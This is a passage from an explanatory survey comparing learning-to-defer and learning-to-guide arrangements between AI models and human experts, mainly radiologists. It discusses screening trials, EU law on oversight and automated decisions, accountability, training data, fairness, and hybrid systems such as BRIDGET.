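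In the newer analysis, combinations also did better on both comparisons when people and AI divided the labour, for instance by handling different parts of a task. This may offer some support for deferral, though deferral divides up whole cases rather than parts of each one. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, which is mildly encouraging for guidance. All these comparisons are exploratory, and experiments that divide the labour may differ from the rest in other ways that explain their results.

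The averages are too coarse for choosing between particular systems. More than 90% of the variation between results in the 2026 analysis reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Its measure of performance includes speed as well as quality, so it doesn't show how much accuracy an hour of work adds. AI agents also searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

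Neither analysis isolates the effect of learned guidance, and Agarwal and his co-authors did not compare it with deferral in either experiment. Their results apply to guidance only to the extent that experts treat a description the way they treat a prediction.

### Deferral on past scans

The evidence for deferral in medicine is also limited because much of it comes from past data. In 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues published CoDoC, a system that learns when to accept an AI model's reading of a medical image and when to defer to clinicians. They tested it using decisions that clinicians had already made. This measures how well the policy sorts cases, but not how well clinicians would read images if they received only the deferred cases.

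A deferral policy that works on past data can also fail on new cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. When the researchers simulated replacing the second of two human readers with the AI, reading time fell by 32% and the number of cancers detected rose by 17.7%. They then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold. A deferral policy that depends on a threshold could have the same problem and send the wrong cases to the radiologist.

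### Breast screening in practice

Breast screening provides the best evidence from working clinics, but its systems mix routing with advice. The programmes studied usually use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, compared double reading with an AI-supported procedure. The software used a risk score from 1 to 10 to route each examination. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The software also advised the radiologists by giving them decision support as they read.

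*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Later results were stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper from July 2026, reports 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it, and a 44% reduction in reading work.

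The latest results concern interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include cancers that the readers missed. There were 12% fewer with AI. That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed only to show that AI support was no worse. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI.

MASAI therefore improved detection while reducing work, so its hospitals did not face the trade-off in the invented example. This was possible because they started with two readers for every examination. A hospital where one radiologist reads each chest scan has no second reading to drop, so it could cut work by a similar amount only by leaving many scans to the model alone. MASAI did not test this, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

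The trial cannot fully separate the effect of routing from the effect of advice, because the women in the AI group received both. Routing removed one reader from low-scoring examinations, so the saving in work must come from routing. It gave no examination more readers than double reading would have, so radiologists probably detected the extra cancers because of how they read with the software's help, or because they paid closer attention to examinations they knew were high-risk.

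Routing of this kind also depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions on past examinations. The older one, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, about 13% of those cancers would have had a single reader with the older version and about 6% with the newer one. Each version gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so most of these cancers, which screening had not caught, would also have had a single reader.

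PRAIM, a German study, was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covers 463,094 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists chose when to use the AI. Two radiologists still read each examination. The software marked some examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklists, which sorted the cases but left the decisions to the radiologists. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software raised an alert. This advice came after the radiologist's judgement, much like an objection in skeptical learning.

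Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. With AI, they also called back slightly fewer women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3), and a larger share of those called back had cancer (17.9% against 14.9%). Because radiologists decided when to use the software, some of the difference may reflect which examinations they used it for.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a third study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score exceeded a set level, the examination went to a consensus conference, even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement performed better than conventional reading. Since the radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading, the benefit came from sending more of the right examinations for discussion.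 Unlike MASAI's routing, which reduced work, this arrangement added work, because every examination kept both readers and some went to a conference that the radiologists alone would not have called.

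## What do law, accountability and data demand of each arrangement?

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, so its hospitals didn't have to consider whether a model may decide a patient's case alone. That question does arise for a hospital in the European Union that adopts strict deferral, and two laws are relevant. The AI Act regulates the design and use of AI systems and sets its heaviest requirements for those it classes as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over the use of their personal data, including rights against some automated decisions.

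### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially if the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision;
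- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not generally require a person to decide, or even look at, every case. Its requirement on automation bias is also modest, since it concerns only awareness, and an overseer can be aware of the bias and still show it.

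These duties do not apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and predicting whether someone will reoffend;
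- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, which include medical devices.

A chest X-ray tool that needs outside certification as a medical device has the later compliance date. Fraud detection, the running example in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, is mostly outside the high-risk category, because Annex III of the EU AI Act exempts it from the entry on credit scoring.

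The Act's requirements for an X-ray tool in 2028 could still change, because the amended Act lets the Commission limit particular requirements where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. The Act also gives systems already on the market a grace period. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The grace period gives providers a reason not to change old designs, but deferral systems need regular updating. Regulators will have to decide whether retraining a deferral policy counts as a significant design change.

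### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The GDPR already applies, and its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Solely automated decisions under these exceptions may use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

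In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the article broadly in the SCHUFA case. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that it made no decisions, since the lender had refused the loan. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would have no effective protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the rule would not cover the company that could.

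### Three scans under the two laws

Suppose a deferral system keeps a scan instead of passing it to a doctor, and labels it "no effusion". If the hospital sends the patient home because of that label, Article 22 very probably applies, since missing a treatable illness is a significant effect. After SCHUFA, calling the label a preparatory step would not help the hospital much if the doctor who discharges the patient has no other information. The hospital therefore needs explicit consent or a suitable law. If it relies on consent, every patient can also ask for a human to intervene, and each scan that a doctor then reads reduces the work saved. Article 14 would allow the arrangement if someone monitored the labels and could reverse them, but strict deferral by itself gives nobody that job.

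If the system defers the scan, a radiologist decides from the image alone, so the diagnosis is not an automated decision. The model's only output is the deferral. Under Article 14, she would need to know what that output means, which is not obvious. Some of the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment may have read "the model defers" as a sign that a condition was absent. The overseer would also need a way to move scans from the classifier's list to the radiologist's.

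With guidance, the radiologist decides every case, so Article 22 appears not to apply. The SCHUFA reasoning makes this less certain, because a court could find that she draws strongly on the text if it amounts to a diagnosis and she nearly always follows it. Such a finding would extend the judgment, which concerned a numerical score from another company, to a paragraph from a hospital's own software. European data-protection authorities had already advised in 2018 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority to change the decision. Article 14 still applies, including its requirement on automation bias.

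ConfGuide filters out unlikely conditions before writing its guidance, so the model alone decides on the conditions it removes. The radiologist never sees them and cannot override the model. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* nevertheless presents ConfGuide as a form of learning to guide, in which "the human is always responsible for the final decision". For the removed conditions, the legal position is the same as for a scan that a deferral system decides without a human. A hospital could fix this by listing the removed conditions and letting the radiologist restore any of them.

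Guidance written by a language model carries an extra data-protection burden. Many of the strongest models run on their owners' servers, so a hospital using one would have to send patient data to another company and perhaps to another country. Punzi and colleagues note that doing so without contractual, technical and organisational safeguards can breach data-protection rules. Running a smaller model locally avoids the transfer but often lowers performance. ConfGuide's text generator ran on two data-centre graphics processors, so a large hospital could plausibly run something similar itself.

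### Does guidance keep responsibility with the expert?

*Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* claims that under guidance "responsibilities cannot be shifted", because the human makes all the decisions "by construction". The decision rule $h(x, g(x))$ does always leave the final choice to the expert. But to be responsible in a fuller sense, the expert also needs enough time, information and authority to choose differently, which the rule does not guarantee.

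Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, such as spotting and overriding a bad recommendation, so the policies make faulty systems look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for failures to front-line staff. He proposes that an agency should have to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the planned oversight works in practice. The public should then be able to review that justification.

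Green studies government algorithms that mostly give scores or recommendations, so his evidence does not show that radiologists would fail to oversee guidance that describes a scan. His remedy is easier to apply to radiology. Before relying on radiologists to catch bad guidance, a hospital could plant errors in the text and count how many they catch.

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described a related danger in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the machine and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over in a confusing situation for which automation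 had left them badly prepared. Many accounts blamed the crash mainly on pilot error.

A guided radiologist could end up in a similar position. Suppose she has three minutes for a scan, and the text includes "heart of normal size" but describes only the right lung. If she misses haze in the left lung, the record will show that she had the image and made the decision, but not that the text directed her attention elsewhere or that her managers set the pace. The report does not name the people who supplied the ratings for training, chose the weight $\lambda$ or wrote the prompt, although they also shaped what she read.

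The flight 447 case resembles deferral even more closely, since the autopilot handed control to the pilots without warning at the hardest moment. A deferred scan, however, arrives complete and waits until the radiologist is ready. Under strict deferral, she decides her cases without the machine's influence and has no part in the cases it decides, so the blame she faces matches her control more closely than it would under guidance. They no longer match if the hospital has her sign off the classifier's labels in bulk.

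More people are responsible for the scans the classifier keeps. The provider answers for the classifier, and the hospital answers for using it. Whoever sets the deferral policy and its penalties also makes decisions about patients, though not about any named patient. In the invented hospital, raising the penalty for each radiologist reading from 0 to 0.06 errors moved 200 ambiguous scans from the radiologist to the model, and the system got ten fewer scans right. A manager who set that penalty accepted those ten errors to save the radiologist 200 readings.

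Critics of deferral can object that so many people share responsibility that none of them may accept it when a patient is injured. Its defenders can reply that a deferral penalty of 0.06 is at least explicit. The hospital can record who set it and why, and an inspector can calculate its effect, whereas the pressure on a radiologist to read quickly is much harder to record or measure. This reply works only if the hospital keeps such a record and gives a named person the power to change the penalty.

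### Past decisions for deferral

To train a deferral policy, developers need the correct label and the expert's own decision for every training case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* describes this requirement as often unfeasible, because organisations introduce a model so that people do not have to review every case. For a team of experts, the usual methods need every expert's decision on every case. If five radiologists each read 10,000 training scans, the hospital pays for 50,000 readings. These would take about 2,300 hours at 2.79 minutes each, the average in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

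The labels must also be independent of the expert. If her readings serve as the truth, she appears to be right every time, and the policy learns to send her far too many cases. In some fields, the decision determines whether anyone learns the truth, a problem known as *selective labels*. A bank never finds out whether a purchase it declined was fraudulent, and a patient sent home with a clear scan may never have a second test. One proposed workaround is to learn from the rewards of actions instead of from labels. A declined purchase then counts as zero whether or not it was fraudulent, while an accepted one counts as a profit or a loss. This method still needs a human decision on every training case.

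An organisation that already uses some form of deferral may have many human decisions but lack the ones needed to train a learning-to-defer system. In the invented hospital, the radiologist reads 300 scans out of 1,000, all ambiguous or context-dependent. After a year, the hospital has thousands of her readings but none of clear scans. Developers can train a model to predict the missing decisions, as Mozannar and Sontag did, but a model trained on her readings of hard scans may be wrong about easy ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* concludes that learning to defer cannot be added as an upgrade to an existing deferral system, and that a deferral system cannot supply the data for its own updates.

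That conclusion is right if the policy never makes exceptions. If the hospital sent the radiologist a random 5% of the scans the classifier would otherwise keep, she would read 35 more per 1,000. Developers could count each of those readings 20 times when they retrain the policy, since each represents 20 kept scans. The estimates would be noisy at first, but they would not have the same bias.

Other remedies aim to get by with fewer expert decisions:

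- Charusaie and colleagues' method, Disagreement on Disagreements, looks for cases on which plausible models of the expert disagree, and asks her to decide only those. Developers use the answers to fill in her likely decisions elsewhere.
- Another method by Hemmer and colleagues converts each case into a numerical summary, learns from a few decisions where the expert tends to be right, and generates artificial expert labels for the remaining cases. Punzi and colleagues report that a few decisions per class were enough in tests.
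- DeCCaF, which Alves, Leitão and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs only one expert's decision on each case. A single model of the whole team estimates how likely each member is to err, and an optimiser then assigns cases to keep the total cost of errors low without exceeding anyone's workload.
- Deferral to a population, from Tailor and colleagues, trains the policy on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one after seeing a few of her past decisions.

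For the five radiologists above, DeCCaF would cut the number of readings needed from 50,000 to 10,000. Ramgolam and colleagues, who combine artificial labels with deferral to a population of experts, used as few as 20 decisions per simulated expert on a task with ten classes. Their system trains on its own prediction about an expert only if it is at least 95% confident in that prediction, and then learns to make the same prediction when the image is heavily distorted. They still used the correct label for every training image, so the method saves experts' time but does not reduce the need for ground truth.

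None of these methods prevents a policy from going out of date. If a new radiologist in the invented hospital is right on 70% of ambiguous scans instead of 80%, the old policy keeps sending them to her, and the system gets ten fewer scans right than it would with an updated policy. Cases can also change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Fraudsters change their methods in response to the system. Changes in the scans the classifier keeps are the most dangerous, because nobody reads those scans.

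### Ratings for guidance

SLOG, the method for training a guidance model, needs an expert's feedback on generated text. In the 2023 version, the expert scores the text itself, while in Banerjee and colleagues' later version, someone rates the decisions the expert makes after reading it. A hospital's archive contains years of unaided readings that could help train a deferral policy, but it contains neither kind of rating, because both require text from a guidance model. An expert also has to read each text with its scan before either rating can be made. The 2023 proposal describes its scores as expensive and therefore scarce. Its own test used scores computed from old reports, so it doesn't show how many ratings from real experts would be enough.

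These ratings also go out of date more quickly than ordinary readings. A rating depends on the text the expert read, so a new text generator may require new ratings, whereas an unaided reading of a scan remains useful when the hospital replaces its classifier. Since SLOG tailors guidance to one expert, a new radiologist may also get text that suits her predecessor. The harm is probably smaller than under deferral because she still sees the scan and can ignore the text.

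Guidance has a clear advantage in data collection because the expert decides every case, so a system in use produces a guided decision on every scan, including the easy ones. Once the hospital learns the correct labels, it can rate these decisions, as the later version of SLOG requires. But it has no record of how the expert would have done alone, so it cannot tell whether the guidance is still helping. Withholding the text on a small random share of scans would let the hospital compare her decisions with and without guidance.

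Prompted systems such as ConfGuide need no ratings but still depend on data. ConfGuide set its filter's threshold using 202 labelled scans, so its limit on missed conditions might not hold with a new scanner or a different mix of patients.

### When abstention widens gaps between groups

A system can become less fair even as it becomes more accurate overall. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Jones and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this for learning to reject. This happens when the model's confidence predicts its errors well for one group of patients but poorly for another.

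In this invented example, a classifier reads 800 scans from group A and 200 from group B. It rejects the scans on which its confidence is low.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if the model decides everything | 80 of 800 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Scans rejected | 100, including 60 of the errors | 20, including 3 of the errors |
| Errors on the scans it keeps | 20 of 700 (2.9%) | 27 of 180 (15%) |
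| Errors after a radiologist reads the rejected scans with 90% accuracy | 30 of 800 (3.8%) | 29 of 200 (14.5%) |

The system's overall error rate falls from 11% to 5.9%, but the gap between the groups grows from 5 percentage points to almost 11. Most of the model's mistakes on group B are confident ones, so rejection doesn't catch them. This could happen if the training data contained few patients from group B.

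Learning to defer can do better, because it may learn that the radiologist outperforms the model on group B even where the model is confident. But a small group contributes little to the ordinary system loss, so the policy may neglect it. The penalty for unequal error rates that Madras and colleagues added is meant to prevent this. For two groups, it has the form

$$L_{\text{fair}} = L(f,r) + \frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\big|\text{FPR}_A-\text{FPR}_B\big| + \big|\text{FNR}_A-\text{FNR}_B\big|\Big)$$

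FPR is the share of healthy patients whom the system classifies as ill, FNR is the share of ill patients whom it classifies as healthy, and $\beta$ is the weight given to equality. Both rates describe the system's final decisions, including the expert's.

Suppose a radiologist misses 10% of effusions in group A and 25% in group B, while the model misses 16% in both. If she decides every case, the gap is 15 points. The most accurate policy gives her group A and the model group B, which reduces the gap to 6 points without any penalty. Adding a strong penalty can do harm. If the groups are the same size and only missed effusions count, any $\beta$ above 1 makes it better to give the model both groups. This closes the gap only by missing more effusions in group A, with no benefit to group B.

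Punzi and colleagues list another constraint, minimax Pareto fairness, which avoids this result. It makes the worst-off group's error rate as low as possible and rules out harming one group when no other group gains. In the example, it would keep the rates at 10% and 16%. Punzi and colleagues still consider fairness an unsolved problem for deferral, since bias can come from the human, the model or the abstention.

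All these methods require training data that records each patient's group, and the GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use the systems, in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. This matters for deferral because a hospital's own choice of costs or thresholds can create a gap between groups that the provider's tests did not show.

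Guidance avoids gaps caused by abstention, but it has no mechanism for correcting the expert's bias. A guidance model may also write worse descriptions for groups that were rare in its training data, and this would barely affect SLOG's loss, which averages over all scans. Leaving decisions to people does not ensure fairness either. Punzi and colleagues cite research in which overseers of decisions about vulnerable groups either failed to check the machine's output or reinforced existing stereotypes. A hospital therefore has to compare error rates between groups under either arrangement.

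The table sets out the practical demands of each arrangement for a hospital in the EU.

| | Learning to defer | Learning to guide |
|---|---|---|
| Legal exposure | Highest for cases the model keeps, which probably need explicit consent or a specific law under Article 22; low for deferred cases | Lower if the expert really decides; higher if she nearly always follows the text or cannot see what a filter removed |
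| Who answers for errors | The expert for deferred cases; the provider, the hospital and whoever set the policy and its costs for the rest | Formally the expert for every case, although the provider and her managers influence what she reads and how long she has |
| Training data | Correct labels and the expert's unaided decisions, including some on cases the model would keep | For SLOG, an expert's scores of the guidance (2023 version) or ratings of the decisions she makes with it (later version); for ConfGuide, a labelled calibration set |
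| Behaviour under change | A new expert or new kinds of case can make the policy send cases to the wrong place, and errors on kept cases may go unnoticed | Text may suit a previous expert or describe new cases badly, but the expert sees every case and may notice |

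## Can one system both defer and guide?

A hospital can use different arrangements for different scans. The simplest combination lets the model decide the clear cases and sends the rest to the radiologist, with guidance where it helps her. In the 1,000-scan example, the model keeps the 700 clear scans and gets 679 right. The radiologist reads the 200 ambiguous scans with guidance and gets 172 right, then reads the 100 context-dependent scans without it and gets 85 right. Together they get 936 right, and she reads 300 scans. Deferral alone also has her read 300 scans but gets 924 right, while guidance alone gets 928 right and has her read all 1,000.

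In symbols, the deferral policy gains a third value:

$$\text{decision}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } r(x) = 0 \\ h(x) & \text{if } r(x) = 1 \\ h(x, g(x)) & \text{if } r(x) = 2 \end{cases}$$

Punzi and colleagues' basic gating function includes only the first two options. The third helps here because each group has a different best option: the model on clear scans (97%), the guided radiologist on ambiguous ones (86%) and the unaided radiologist on context-dependent ones (85%). With accurate estimates of all three, a combined policy can never do worse than deferral or guidance alone, because it can make the same choices as either.

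Guidance can also change which scans the radiologist should read. If each reading counts as 0.06 errors, as before, pure deferral leaves the ambiguous scans to the model. With guidance, her accuracy on those scans is 86%, or 80% after the 6-point penalty for reading. That is still above the model's 75%, so she should read them. The combined system then scores 918 after the penalty for readings, compared with 908 for pure deferral.

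All of the combination's advantage over deferral comes from the ambiguous scans, so it disappears if guidance does not help the radiologist there. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes when that is likely. It defines the benefit of assistance as the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for using it badly. When their information overlaps heavily, the penalty is so large that assistance is never the best choice, and the best design switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. A radiologist and a model that look at the same scan may well have this much overlap.

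The policy also depends on good estimates of her accuracy with and without guidance. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the rise from 80% to 86% on ambiguous scans would take about 600 readings with guidance and 600 without. Detecting the fall from 85% to 84% on context-dependent scans would take about 20,000 of each. Few hospitals could collect that many, and guiding her on all 300 deferred scans would lose only one correct answer, so that simpler rule is probably good enough.

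### Three choices on chest X-rays

Sun and colleagues built a system that can do both. For each condition on each scan, it chooses among the AI's answer, an unaided radiologist and a radiologist who sees the AI's output. On Collab-CXR, the system was right 97.5% of the time and deferred 38.2% of cases. The best single arrangement, which used assisted radiologists for every case, was right 92.3% of the time. Deferral without the assisted option was right 92.0% of the time, the same as the AI alone.

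The size of this gain is hard to explain. A policy that received only the name of the condition also reached 97.5%. Such a policy cannot tell one scan from another, so it can only pick one kind of reader for each of the 14 conditions. This can gain five points only if the readers' accuracy differs widely on individual conditions. Ordinary deferral should then have gained something too, by giving each condition to the better of the AI and the unaided radiologist. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary deferral overfitted, meaning it learned chance patterns in a small dataset. Researchers could check the result by using half of the 324 scans to choose the best reader for each condition and the other half to test those choices.

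The combined system also did better than ordinary deferral on two larger collections, CheXpert (98.8% against 95.0%) and VinDr-CXR (96.9% against 95.3%). Neither collection includes readings with AI assistance, so Sun and colleagues simulated them by flipping correct labels at a set rate for each condition. The results therefore show that the policy can exploit differences between readers when they exist, but not how much assistance would help real radiologists on those scans.

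The best policy on Collab-CXR used an ordinary classification loss to predict whether each reader would be right. A policy trained with a formal surrogate loss for deferral reached only 94.4%, so the surrogate's proven consistency gave no advantage on a dataset this small.

### Choosing whom to ask and what to show

With several experts and several kinds of advice, a policy has to choose a pair. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, work out the best choice. Let $e_{jk}(x)$ be the chance that expert $j$ is wrong on case $x$ after seeing advice $k$, where $k=0$ means no advice. With a fee $\beta_j$ for the expert and $\gamma_k$ for the advice, the policy should choose the pair with the lowest

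$$e_{jk}(x) + \beta_j + \gamma_k$$

It makes this choice before anyone sees the advice, because the point is to pay only for advice that someone will use.

Montreuil and colleagues prove that an obvious way to train such a policy, multiplying a surrogate loss for choosing the expert by one for choosing the advice, can pick the wrong expert even with unlimited data. Suppose one expert has an expected cost of 0.10 alone and 0.90 with the advice, while a second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But with exponential losses, the product method in effect gives each expert a score of $2\sqrt{uv}$, where $u$ and $v$ are her two costs, and picks the expert with the lowest score. It picks the second expert, who scores 0.40, because the first expert's score of 0.60 includes the cost of bad advice that the system would never show her.

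Their alternative compares every pair with a reference expert who works without advice, because her result is available for every training case. For instance, a pair might be wrong 10% of the time when the reference expert is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong. If she is wrong on 20% of cases, the pair's error rate is $0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.20$. In tests on fact-checking and fraud detection, this method had the lowest average loss at every penalty for using advice, though the margins were small (0.576 against 0.584 in one fact-checking comparison).

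The "experts" in those tests were all computer models. This makes training much easier, because researchers can run a model on the same claim with each piece of advice in turn. But a radiologist who has read one piece of guidance cannot then read the scan as if she had not seen it.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, get round this by comparing different people on the same case, some with help and some without. They define the value of showing help as

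$$\text{VoI}(x) = r_0(x) - r_1(x)$$

where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the average person's chance of error without help and with it. If the system can show help on only a limited share of cases, it should pick those with the highest positive values. The person makes every decision in their system, but a combined system could use the same estimate to choose which deferred scans need guidance.

A common shortcut is to offer help when the model is uncertain about a case. Giacchetta and colleagues compared this rule with one based on the value of help, using recorded decisions about whether emails were fraudulent. People were correct about 79% of the time without help and 76% when they always saw a model's label. The rule based on the value of help raised accuracy to about 81% when it could show the label on 30% of emails. The rule based on uncertainty never did better than showing nothing, because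 uncertainty measures how hard a case is, not whether help would improve the answer.

They then ran two live studies with 545 people in total, comparing help that the policy chose with help that people requested. On distorted photographs, people were more accurate when the policy chose (80% against 77%). On emails, accuracy did not differ significantly (82% against 83%). People followed the model's label on 96% of emails when they had requested it, but on only 85% when they had not. A combined system would also send guidance that the expert had not requested, so developers should measure how accurate she is when she receives it.

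### BRIDGET and changes of command

The systems above choose an arrangement for each case. BRIDGET, proposed by Mazzoni and colleagues, instead changes who is in command for a whole run of cases.

The system starts in the human-in-command phase, which is skeptical learning with explanations on request. The radiologist decides every scan, and the model flags some of her labels as possibly wrong and learns from her final ones. She can also correct an explanation when the model predicts the right label for the wrong reason.

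The model takes command only if three conditions hold:

1. The radiologist has decided more than a set number of cases in this phase.
2. The model's average accuracy, measured against her final decisions with more weight on recent ones, is above a set level.
3. She designates the model as the main decision-maker.

In the machine-in-command phase, the system calculates the model's *belief* in each label by multiplying the model's probability for that label by its past accuracy when it gave that label. Suppose the model gives "no effusion" a probability of 0.90, and 95% of its recent "no effusion" labels were correct. The belief is 0.855, so the label passes if the threshold $\beta$ is 0.80. If the model gives "effusion" a probability of 0.85 but its past accuracy with that label is 70%, the belief is only 0.595, and the radiologist decides that scan. The system can also show her similar cases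 on which the model is unsure, so this step both defers the scan and offers something close to guidance.

To discourage over-reliance, BRIDGET also sends her some of the scans that pass. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the model's label only if the number is below the threshold $\beta$. When $\beta$ is 0.80, she checks about a fifth of the passing scans. The same threshold therefore controls how many uncertain scans she receives and how many confident ones she checks, which a hospital would want to set separately. Lowering it to 0.50 would send her fewer uncertain scans but make her check half of the confident ones. Mazzoni and colleagues describe this as a simple implementation, and a separate rate for random checks would fix the problem.

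The system alerts the radiologist if it has sent her more than a set number of scans because of low belief, or if the model's average accuracy falls below a threshold. She can then take command again. The first condition has no time limit, so even a stable model will eventually trigger it. If 10 scans in every 100 have low belief and the limit is 50, the alert comes after about 500 scans. During this phase the model learns only from scans the radiologist sees, because training on its own unchecked labels would reinforce its mistakes.

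The 2024 paper reports no experiments. The abstract of the version Mazzoni and colleagues published in 2025 mentions none either, and there appears to be no later test of the system.

Mazzoni and colleagues don't train a separate deferral policy because they expect the model to approximate the expert well by the time of the handover. This central assumption is also doubtful, because a model that imitates her may repeat her errors, as in skeptical learning. If it has learned from her to miss faint effusions, it has high confidence on those scans and seldom refers them to her. If a random check sends her one, she makes the same mistake, so the model's measured accuracy goes up.

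Even without such a blind spot, imitation loses most of the benefit of deferral. A perfect copy of the radiologist in the invented hospital would get 903 scans right, as she does alone. Learned deferral gets 924 because she and the model make different mistakes. Imitation can improve on her if her errors are random slips, since the model may learn her usual judgement without them. But BRIDGET still does not estimate where she is more likely than the model to be right, so its handovers are closer to learning to reject than to learning to defer.

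Mazzoni and colleagues suggest that developers could use the radiologist's decisions to train a deferral policy at the end of the first phase. The developers would also need confirmed diagnoses to compare with her decisions. A second radiologist could do the random checks, which would expose at least the errors that the two radiologists do not share.

### Combining two answers to one case

A system can also ask the expert for her answer and then combine it with the model's. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) presents methods for this. For each case, the system decides whether an expert's answer is worth its cost. If it asks her, it makes the final prediction from both the case and her answer.

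One version uses three models to estimate the probability of each label, how the expert is likely to answer, and how each possible answer would change the label probabilities. If the expected improvement from her answer is greater than the cost of asking, the system asks her.

In an invented example, the model gives a scan a 50% chance of effusion, 45% of atelectasis and 5% of pneumonia. The radiologist answers "pneumonia". In past cases, she gave this answer for 80% of pneumonia cases, 30% of atelectasis cases and 2% of effusions. Multiplying each probability by the matching rate gives 0.010 for effusion, 0.135 for atelectasis and 0.040 for pneumonia. Atelectasis is now the most likely, at 73% of the total. Strict deferral could not produce this answer, because it uses either the model's choice or the radiologist's, and neither chose atelectasis.

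With only two possible labels, if the expert gives a bare "yes" or "no" and her answers are at all informative, combining her answer with the model's prediction is no better than adopting her answer. Asking her is worthwhile only if her answer could change the decision. If the model predicts "yes", only her "no" could change it, so whenever she is worth asking, the final decision matches her answer. Similarly, Wilder and colleagues found in practice that, in one of their two approaches, adopting the person's answer worked better than training a separate model to combine the answers.

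They tested the methods on recorded human answers for two tasks, sorting galaxies into five classes and finding cancer in images of lymph nodes. They mainly asked whether to train the predictive model together with the policy that decides when to ask a human. On galaxies, joint training reduced the total loss from errors and queries by an average of 39% for the smallest models in the three-model version, and by about 9% for larger ones. This agrees with the theory that joint training helps most when a model is too limited to do everything well.

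On the cancer task, more than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the images, or about 13 of 127. The separately trained model was wrong on 29% of that group, while the jointly trained model classified all of it correctly. In exchange, the jointly trained model made more errors on images that pathologists almost always read correctly, and the overall loss fell by only about 2%.

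Other work applies the idea to different kinds of answer. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) concerns numerical predictions, where ordinary deferral adopts the expert's figure unchanged. It proposes learning to correct the figure, which would help if a radiologist consistently measured nodules as 2 millimetres too large. According to the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, a 2025 method by Yáñez and colleagues combines the judgements of any number of people and machines, if each can state how confident it is. Including people improved the results even on tasks where machines performed better.

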